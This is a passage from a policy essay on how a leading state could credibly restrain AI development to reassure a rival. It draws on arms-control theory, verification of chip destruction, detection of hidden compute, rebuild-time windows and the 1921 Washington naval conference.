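Carlsmith proposes preparing for restraint before anyone is certain it is necessary, which he calls "building the brakes". Governments would create the means to slow or stop AI development, and use them if stronger evidence showed that safety required it. He criticises opponents who reject restraint even though they accept that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity in some realistic scenarios, writing that their plan in those scenarios amounts to dying.

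Brakes differ from foreclosure because a government with brakes can still go ahead. Carlsmith would like any system of restraint to include a way to approve new AI once it is safe enough. He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, since every year of delay has downsides too.

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use it. The system he has in mind would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict some research. He lists 15 developments that could undermine this system and rates how easily each could be reversed.

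| Barnett's rating | Number of developments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Chips spreading too widely to track; society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | States refusing inspections; AI companies gaining political influence |

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could, as it is or after modification, cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another system that could. He argues that once such a model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, a problem he calls unsolved. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Someone could also have taken a copy before inspectors arrived, and the developer itself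 could have done so more easily than an outsider.

This is a serious problem for a leader that hopes to build first and foreclose later. If the rival will not believe that the model is gone, the deal may become impossible as soon as the leader finishes building. In the worked example, the chance of losing the offer would then be close to 100%, far above the 63% at which waiting stops making sense. Destroying data centres would not help much, because a few hidden chips could run the model. A leader that wants to keep both choices open would do better to leave the system unbuilt while keeping the engineers and chips needed to build it.

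Governments may also fail to notice when they are about to lose the option of restraint. Barnett observes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, a government cannot tell whether it is already in the critical period. Barnett therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor how people use chips, requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and talking to rival states. None of these steps would halt AI development, and he expects them to cost relatively little today.

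Barnett makes a stronger case for preparing to restrain AI than for restraining it immediately. The ratings are his own judgements, and he does not claim to know when the window will close. The estimates he cites for algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly reduction in the computing power needed for a given level of ability. But if governments would give up as little as he believes by following his recommendations, they don't need a precise date to justify them.

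### Is the hedge still worth its price?

A hedge is a capability that a state keeps in reserve in case an agreement fails or threats change. Some people who accept that a hedge has drawbacks still want the leader to have one, because they expect cooperation to be fragile.

Carlsmith is concerned that an international body judging whether new AI systems were safe might need access to a country's most sensitive research, and that its staff might pass that research to a rival. The leader would then lose its advantage in algorithms and could not recover it if the rival left the agreement. Carlsmith would not be surprised if democracies lost some or all of their lead through restraint, although an agreement could in principle keep every country in its existing position.

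Others would rather gain a larger lead first and negotiate afterwards. Carlsmith cites a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI.

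Both plans protect the leader if talks fail, but they require it to build the systems its rival fears most. They also delay the leader's promise until the leader could break it with the least risk. Aschenbrenner hopes a deal would avert a last-ditch attack or sabotage by China, but a rival that could see defeat coming might act before it received the offer.

The hedge might also protect the leader less than the 100 in the worked example suggests. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. Each believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the leader has reason to race too, both to lower the risk and to shape the world that follows. But winning would reduce the chance of extinction only from 60% to 50%. Persuading or forcing the rival to stop could reduce it to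 10%, if the leader stopped too.

If the rival is holding back, racing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%. A leader with these beliefs could have good reason to keep its promise even if nothing bound it to. The danger is a rival that does not share them. Carlsmith warns that a government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. The case for a hedge is strongest against such a rival, because the leader's restraint would not slow it.

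## Can an offer be large enough to be believed and small enough to be safe?

In the worked example, the leader lost 5 more by giving up the whole capability than it gained from the deal. But a leader can also give up only part of a capability, for instance by destroying its most powerful models and keeping weaker ones. A deal is then possible only if the smallest offer the rival would accept is no larger than the largest offer the leader can make without ending up worse off than with no deal.

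### Why it can be dangerous to prove good intentions

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Two peaceful states may therefore arm against each other out of fear. Scholars known as defensive realists think a state can escape this problem by changing its forces in ways that show its intentions, such as scrapping the tanks it would need for an invasion. Offensive realists reply that states can never know each other's intentions.

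Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that the defensive realists' account was incomplete, because a gesture that an aggressor would be unwilling to copy will often leave a peaceful state more vulnerable too. A state that scraps a few old tanks stays safe but proves little about its intentions, while one that scraps most of its army may be unable to defend itself.

How bad this problem is depends partly on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and whether attack or defence is easier. The usual view, which goes back to Jervis, is that reassurance works best when the difference is visible and defence has the advantage. Montgomery disagrees about the defensive advantage, arguing that when defence is cheap and effective, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. A peaceful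 state would then have to make much larger concessions to stand out.

An offensive advantage doesn't help either. Yoder points out that a peaceful state that buys only defensive weapons then gets less security for its money. Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when others can tell attack from defence and neither has the advantage.

A defensive advantage still makes a nervous rival safer, whatever the leader intends. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best under a large defensive advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. That point may be close to the balance at which Montgomery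 thinks states can most safely prove their motives.

Montgomery illustrates his argument with three cases. In the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, the same battleships could protect a country's trade or threaten its enemy's, so neither side could give them up without weakening its own defences. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his army, he was also shifting towards nuclear missiles, so a suspicious American could see the cuts as a change of weapons rather than of aims. Mikhail Gorbachev went much further in the 1980s. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe how he gave up some of the Soviet military's most advanced systems, especially the Oka missile. Such concessions were probably less risky for him because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

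### How much inspection is safe

Inspections pose a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state will sign an arms control deal only if it can see enough to catch the other side cheating. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. The inspected state therefore has to limit what they see, or the other side might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

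In Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating is such an obstacle because inspections can reveal information of military value. If they revealed none, two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing the inspectors' access until a cheat was sure to get caught.

Iraq shows how an honest state can look guilty. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But that office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections at these sites. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think the confusion contributed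 to the 2003 war.

Better inspection methods can sometimes make an offer both believable and safe. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. They later suggested inspecting only one missile factory on each side, and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided the checks were good enough and signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

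AI looks like a hard case by these standards. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections must be more intrusive when a capability is small, easy to deploy at many sites or hard to distinguish from civilian technology. For this reason, they expect large warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyberweapons.

They also argue that a complete ban needs closer monitoring than a partial limit. A few hidden nuclear weapons make little difference if a country is allowed a hundred, but they matter enormously if every other country has none. Similarly, if a leader and its rival both gave up more of their AI, each might be more exposed to hidden systems and might have to let inspectors see more of what remained.

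### When an offer can satisfy both sides

The earlier example can show when an offer would work. Let k be the share of the capability that the leader gives up, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. As before, the deal is worth B = 15 to the leader, the whole capability is worth H = 100 in an emergency, and the chance of an emergency is p = 0.20. The leader loses kpH on average, so it should accept if

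k ≤ B/(pH) = 15/20 = 0.75

Patell and Guest stress that restraint serves the leader's own interests and is not a favour to the rival. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

The rival has a different calculation. Let θ be the probability it assigns to the leader being restrained, D the amount it would lose if an aggressive leader exploited the whole capability, and C the cost of refusing the offer, perhaps through an arms race or a preventive attack. It should accept if

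(1 − θ)(1 − k)D ≤ C

Suppose θ is 0.5, D is 100 and C is 20. The left side is then 50(1 − k), so the rival accepts only if k is at least 0.6. Any offer between 0.6 and 0.75 would satisfy both sides. In general, an offer works if

1 − C/[(1 − θ)D] ≤ k ≤ B/(pH)

The two governments would still have to bargain within this range. At an offer of 0.6, the leader gains 3 and the rival is no better off than if it had refused. At 0.75, the rival gains 7.5 and the leader gains nothing.

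The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Least the rival accepts | Most the leader accepts | Offers that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Chance that the rival cheats falls from 8% to 2% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Chance of a third-party breakout rises from 7% to 20% | 0.60 | 0.49 | None |
| Rival's cost of refusing rises from 20 to 30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
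| Rival's possible loss doubles from 100 to 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | None |

If the rival is less likely to cheat, the leader can give up the whole capability and still gain from the deal. The chance of an emergency falls to about 14%, so the leader loses about 14 on average by giving it up, slightly less than the deal is worth. The leader therefore benefits from anything that makes cheating harder, and so does an honest rival, because the leader can then offer the rival more.

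A more dangerous third party can ruin the deal through no fault of the leader or the rival. If the chance of a breakout is 20%, the chance of an emergency rises to about 31%, and the leader can no longer give up even half of its capability. The rival would accept an offer that small only if it thought the leader was at least 61% likely to be restrained.

The last row of the table shows how the power-shift problem could undo a deal. As AI improves, the rival has more to lose, so an offer that once reassured it might no longer be enough. The leader's reserve might also become more valuable in an emergency, which would make the leader less willing to give it up.

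### What the formula leaves out

The most important assumption is that the leader's protection and the rival's danger both fall in proportion to k. If the leader gives up half its capability, it loses half its protection and the rival faces half the danger. This may not hold for real capabilities. If a fifth of the leader's AI were enough to overpower the rival, the rival would be no safer until the leader had given up more than four-fifths, which is above the leader's limit of 0.75.

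The leader might also find a part that frightens the rival greatly but does little to protect the leader. Suppose it accounts for 60% of the danger to the rival and only 30% of the leader's protection. By giving it up, the leader would lose an average of 6 instead of 12. Even if the chance of a third-party breakout were 20%, the average loss would be about 9, so the deal would still be worthwhile.

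This is one reason Montgomery's condition about telling attack from defence matters so much. If the leader can separate the two, it can give up the means of attack and keep most of its protection; otherwise it has to give up both.

The formula also assumes that the rival believes the leader has given up what it promised. If the rival were only 70% confident of this, even an offer of 0.75 would reduce the danger by just over half on average, and the rival would refuse. With these numbers, no offer works unless the rival is at least 80% confident.

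The chance of an emergency may also depend on the size of the offer. A rival might be more tempted to cheat against a leader that had given up most of its AI, which would lower the leader's limit below 0.75. The option value of waiting would lower it further. But a generous offer might also convince the rival that the leader was probably restrained. If θ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the rival would accept an offer of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

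### Do generous gestures change minds?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model in which some offer is always large enough to be believed and small enough to be safe, however little the two sides trust each other at first. In the model, two states cooperate on a minor issue before moving on to a more important one. If the first issue is too minor, a hostile state will cooperate to deceive the other, and if it is too important, a peaceful state won't take the risk. Kydd showed that there is a level in between at which only peaceful states will cooperate.

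Yoder and Haynes (2021) tested this in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, over 18 sessions. The computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the probability (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that their partner was benign.

Each pair played two rounds, choosing simultaneously each time whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these two payments were reversed. Either type earned 33 cents if neither player cooperated and nothing if their partner exploited them. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning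 50 cents if they were right.

The results supported the basic idea. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of all cooperative moves in the first round, so cooperation revealed little about a player's type. At the highest stakes, their share rose to nearly 85%, which made cooperation more informative, but they cooperated less often because they had more to lose. Pairs of benign players therefore did best when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high.

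However, they cooperated far less than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the rate never rose much above 40%, and even when trust was high it peaked at 54%. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The starting level of trust made a large difference in the laboratory, contrary to Kydd's claim that peaceful states could reassure each other however mistrustful they were at first.

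Some players earned less because they were too cautious. In one high-trust condition, a benign player who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for one who didn't. Yoder and Haynes also found that benign players who should have cooperated but refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

Undergraduates playing for a dollar are a poor guide to how governments with nuclear weapons would behave. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might behave more rationally, which would bring the results closer to Kydd's predictions. But officials also have far more to lose, so they may be even more reluctant to risk trusting a rival.

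The formula gives the offer a rival would need at each of the experiment's three levels of trust. A rival that thinks the leader is two-thirds likely to be restrained would accept an offer of 0.4. At one-half it would need 0.6, and at one-third it would need 0.7, which is barely within the leader's limit. A rival that assumed the worst, with θ at zero, would need 0.8, which is above the limit, so no offer would work. Many players stayed suspicious even after their partner had cooperated, so a leader would be unwise to count on its offer changing the rival's mind. An offer that protects the rival even if it trusts the leader no more than before would be safer.

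### Is AI more like a sword or a shield?

AI often fails Montgomery's first condition because the same system can serve for both attack and defence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system searches a computer network for weaknesses that a defender could repair or an attacker could exploit. A leader that gave up such a system to reassure its rival would also lose a way of protecting itself.

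The leader would probably lose civilian benefits too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to limit the valuable civilian ones. The formula counts only what a capability is worth in an emergency, so if the leader would also lose everyday benefits, it could reasonably give up less.

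Nobody knows whether AI satisfies Montgomery's other condition, a neutral balance between attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI defences may also speed up attacks and shift the balance unpredictably. It cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase that advantage.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity may depend on who is defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even a modest attacker has the advantage over an organisation that spends nothing on defence. Some large American technology companies already invest in AI-based defences, but a small hospital may not. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model might be better at finding weaknesses while another is better at repairing them. Knowing how widely AI has spread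 is therefore not enough to tell which side will benefit.

The leader and the rival may also disagree about how much the leader is giving up. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about its effect on the balance of power. A leader might sincerely believe it had offered 65% of its capability while the rival put the figure at 50%. The rival would then refuse an offer that should have satisfied both sides.

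A deal may be most likely over narrow AI systems that clearly threaten the rival and do little else for the leader. A system trained to track a rival's nuclear-armed submarines could be an example. It would alarm a rival that relied on those submarines for deterrence, but it would hardly help the leader stop a private group from building dangerous AI in secret. The leader could give it up without losing much, although the rival would still have to worry about how quickly the leader could train another.

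## Can AI capability be given up for good?

A leader that deletes a submarine-tracking system still has the engineers who built it, the chips that ran it and the data that trained it. The longer the leader would need to rebuild the system, the more the deletion protects the rival. Nuclear disarmament has the same problem, because a state that dismantles its warheads still knows how to make them. In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nevertheless agreed that disarmament should be irreversible.

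### A fiction or a scale?

Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". A 2022 conference report had suggested that the world could achieve it only by eliminating all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and abandoning nuclear fission. Ford thinks even this would not be enough, because states that built nuclear weapons from scratch once could do it again, and much more easily now that everyone knows it is possible.

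Ford also doubts that irreversible disarmament is always desirable. States arm because they feel threatened, and a state that could never rearm might be unable to counter an aggressor. He believes the United States would have cut its arsenal more slowly after the Cold War if it had not kept some warheads in reserve. The country also shrank its weapons factories so much that they cannot now produce many additional warheads, and he fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals.

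Some plans for a disarmed world have relied on the ability to rearm. In a 1984 book, Jonathan Schell proposed that each former nuclear power should be able to rebuild its arsenal if another did. Ford thinks such a balance would probably be unworkable, and Schelling thought so too.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, accept that any state with the will and the resources can rearm. They suggest calling states "unarmed" rather than "disarmed". They keep the word "irreversibility" but use it for a scale of how costly and difficult rearming would be. Near the top of the scale, a state has destroyed the fissile cores of its warheads, disposed of its other weapons-usable material, and closed or converted the plants that could make more. Rearming would then be slow, expensive and likely to attract attention.

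Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, also treat irreversibility as a spectrum. They point out that the steps inspiring the most confidence are expensive and require highly intrusive inspections. States would also have to keep up the effort long after the last weapon was gone, because the knowledge of how to build them would survive.

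Ford agrees that the time, cost and difficulty of rearming fall on a scale, and his complaint about American weapons factories depends on this. The United States still knows how to make warheads but cannot make many quickly, and he thinks its rivals have noticed. His stronger point is that a state may be wise to stop short of the top of the scale, which is also true of a leader in AI.

### What a leader could surrender

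A leader can delete a model's weights in moments, but can restore the model almost at once if a copy survives. According to Barnett, even tamper-proof records of the whole training process might not rule out a copy, because someone could have reconstructed the weights from physical signals the chips gave off.

If no copy survives, the leader has to train the model again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes figures that suggest how long this would take. By its calculations, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, often used as a unit of AI computing power, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Training some models close to the frontier in 2025 took a few times as many operations.

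At the same rate, 1,000 chips would finish in about 12 days. A model that needed a thousand times as much computation would take 100,000 chips about four months. These figures leave out failed attempts and the work of preparing data. Even so, a leader that kept its chips, data and code could probably replace a deleted model within months.

No government can recall weights that a developer has published. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues expect the weights of many of them to be public. The treaty they propose would let people keep using these models and limit only further training.

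Chips are easier to check because inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests recording each chip's unique identifier and comparing a data centre's electricity use with the amount its declared chips should need. The draft treaty would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, and would generally ban salvaging parts. Disabling chips with remote locks would be milder than destroying them, but the leader could regain the use of its chips sooner.

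How quickly the leader could replace destroyed chips depends on whether the chip factories are still running. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that producing a new generation of more secure AI chips might take four years. Replacing a large stock of ordinary chips could take less time, since the designs already exist. A leader that needed only enough chips for one dangerous project might have them much sooner.

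Demolishing a large data centre would be visible from space, but the leader could move the chips elsewhere first. Demolition might then delay the leader by only a few months. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities, although some governments might have to build more space. A smaller project would need little construction, since about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

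Closing the chip factories would probably delay the leader longest. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A rival would also have a good chance of noticing a replacement factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

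However, no single leader owns this supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States alone could not surrender either company, and China is developing its own supply chain. Existing chips would also typically keep working for a few years after the factories closed.

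The leader cannot surrender the algorithms it has discovered, because its researchers remember them. It can ban further research, but it could secretly resume it at once, and a rival might see no sign of this. The draft treaty offers an indirect check by restricting training runs above a certain size to methods on an approved list. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would then have reason to suspect secret research.

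Disbanding research teams might slow the leader more. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview them about their work. Barnett adds that other states might notice if many of the best researchers joined a secret programme. But the leader could rehire its researchers, probably within months, and would need fewer of them if AI systems could do the research.

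The leader could also give up its legal authority, for instance by banning the training of models above a certain size. A rival could read the new law, but the legislature could repeal it in days, and the chips and engineers would still be there. The law is more useful for making companies surrender what they own. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property, but would have to compensate the owners.

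To make its AI capability slow to restore, a leader in AI would have to give up both its model weights and its chips, and prevent chip factories from supplying replacements.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence for decades if necessary, but they do not recommend destroying the world's AI chips. They accept that destroying the chips would give other states more time to stop a breakout if algorithms did not improve. But they think inspectors could monitor the chips instead, and they doubt that the extra time is worth losing today's AI services.

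### Proving destruction and finding hidden chips

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip that a leader hands over for destruction. Suppose it hands over a million, of which 1,000 are fakes. If inspectors test each chip with a probability of one in 1,000, their chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Testing one in 200 would raise the chance above 99%. *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses the same calculation for tampered chips leaving a factory. But sampling can't reveal chips that the leader never declared.

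*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting hidden computing as a separate problem from checking declared computing. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

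States could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work against loyal staff or good liars. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a leader that had secretly kept a copy of its weights would need far fewer chips to run it.

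Hidden chips may be the hardest part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for restricting AI or verifying the restrictions, and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. One of the eight, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, includes ways to search for hidden chips, such as satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a facility would have to be to escape detection by such methods.

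| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity use | What an observer would see | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A container with no noticeable outside cooling | 10,000 to 30,000 |

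Satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100s if the owners don't try to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state actively hiding its chips could have secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

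Ownership records could narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate survey of large data centres, it located the buildings holding 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, but that about a million might still be unaccounted for. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered these chips in one place, but 1% of them would be enough for a facility of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

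### The rebuild window

Even if a rival is sure to notice the leader rebuilding, it must notice early enough to respond. Suppose the rival would take 2 months to detect the work and 4 more to respond, perhaps by protecting its submarines or sabotaging the project. The leader's rebuild time, or how long it needs to restore the capability, must then be longer than 6 months.

The leader also needs to be able to rebuild before a cheating rival can finish its breakout. If the breakout would take 12 months and the leader would detect it after 3, the leader would have 9 months left to rebuild. A rebuild time between 6 and 9 months would therefore protect both sides.

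In general, let T be the leader's rebuild time, d the time the rival needs to detect rebuilding, r the time it needs to respond, b the length of the rival's breakout, and m the time the leader needs to detect the breakout. The condition is

d + r < T < b − m

A workable rebuild time exists only if b is greater than d + r + m, which is 9 months in the example. If the rival could break out in 6 months, no rebuild time would work, because the leader would have to rebuild in under 3 months while the rival would still need the rebuild to take more than 6.

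Slower detection by either side narrows the window. If the rival needed 5 months instead of 2 to notice the leader rebuilding, the minimum would rise from 6 months to 9 and the window would close. If the leader took 6 months to notice the breakout, the maximum would fall to 6 months and the window would also close. Better monitoring by either side could therefore make a deal possible without changing what the leader gives up.

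Equal sacrifices might not make both sides safe. Suppose both gave up the same capability and each needed 12 months to restore it. If the rival cheated and the leader noticed after 3 months, the leader would finish 3 months behind. To catch up in time, it would have to rebuild faster than the rival.

But then the rival could not protect itself by rebuilding. If the leader needed 8 months to rebuild and the rival needed 12, and the rival noticed after 2 months, it would finish 6 months after the leader. It would have to rely on some other response, and the 4 months in the example would be enough only if that response were ready.

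The window may not exist if the leader holds back alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if the United States noticed immediately that China was carrying on, it would have to rebuild in less than six months to stay ahead. But given the detection and response times in the example, China would need the rebuilding to take more than six months.

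Scher and colleagues think that if China paused too, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. With a breakout time of 24 months and the other numbers unchanged, the window would run from 6 to 21 months. These estimates are for catching up with the 2025 frontier. A decisive advantage might take much longer to reach, which would give the leader more time.

### Why the window moves

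How long an agreement could last depends heavily on how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for computing power. Barnett cites estimates that this need falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Nuclear disarmament has no close equivalent, because the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall at a similar rate.

Suppose the leader's rebuild time is 8 months and the rival's breakout time is 12, and both are spent entirely on training a model on a fixed number of chips. After about three months of progress at the threefold rate, these times would fall to 6 and 9 months, and the window would be closed. At the sixtyfold rate, it would close in under four weeks. Real projects also need time for construction, hiring and testing, so the window would probably last longer, but it would still shrink.

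Better algorithms would also make cheating harder to detect. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after about two years at the threefold rate, or about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. A project that would be hard to hide today could then fit in a facility small enough to escape notice. As both sides took longer to detect cheating, the minimum rebuild time would rise and the maximum would fall.

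Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery could close the window before the two governments had time to renegotiate.

Other developers could shorten the rebuild time by publishing the weights of their models. Suppose the best freely available models are a year behind the leader's. If the leader deletes its best model today, it can download an equivalent in a year. After six months, it is therefore at most six months from regaining the capability, and that delay is too short for the rival in the example. If the public models are only six months behind, the delay is too short from the first day.

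The rival could download the same model, so the leader would not regain its monopoly. But a leader with far more chips could run many more copies, so it might still gain an advantage. An agreement to delete weights would therefore need to cover developers who publish their models, including those in other countries.

AI could still become more capable if the number of chips were frozen. At the threefold rate, two years from now a country could use its existing chips to train a model that would require nine times as many today. At the sixtyfold rate, the model would require 3,600 times as many today. Developers can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research, because they could discover better algorithms without another large training run.

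These calculations may overstate progress under a freeze, when the supply of chips would be fixed. Researchers test new ideas on chips, and the historical rates come from a period when they had more chips each year. Even so, Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading training across many small sites. It would still allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the permitted level of computing power from becoming dangerous. The research restrictions would be one of the hardest parts of the agreement to check, since a small team can work on an algorithm without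 a large data centre.

If research continued at the threefold rate, a leader whose rebuild time depended on its computing power would have to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips every year to keep that time constant. If it started with 100,000 chips, it would have about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. A secret facility large enough to replace those 1,200 could look much like a supermarket from above.

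## What did states do when weapons posed the same choice?

No government has yet destroyed its AI chips to reassure a rival, but the United States has several times given up, or offered to give up, weapons in which it had an advantage. It offered to scrap battleships in 1921 and atomic bombs in 1946, renounced biological weapons in 1969, and made deep cuts to its nuclear arsenal after the Cold War. Each time, American officials had to decide what to keep in case the restraint failed.

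### Battleships, 1921–22

After the First World War, Britain still had the strongest navy, but the United States was building a new generation of capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. The American advantage lay more in its capacity to build ships than in its existing fleet. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a three-way race in which the United States could spend more easily than Britain or Japan. The British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took up almost a third of national spending.

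On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 unfinished capital ships and 15 older ones. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* put the total at 845,740 tons. The official record of the speeches, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), puts American spending on the unfinished ships at more than $330 million. Some were over 80% complete. In return, Hughes wanted Britain and Japan to make cuts too, and all three countries to stop building capital ships for at least ten years.

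| Country | Tons it would give up | Tons it would keep | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,650 | 63% |
| Britain | 583,375 | 604,450 | 49% |
| Japan | 448,928 | 299,700 | 60% |

The first column counts unfinished ships at their full planned size, so it overstates what each navy would lose immediately. Japan would also cancel eight ships it had not yet started.

Hughes said that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone. President Warren Harding was blunter in private, telling a journalist what would happen if the other powers refused: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, took the danger of a race seriously because he doubted Britain could afford to compete.

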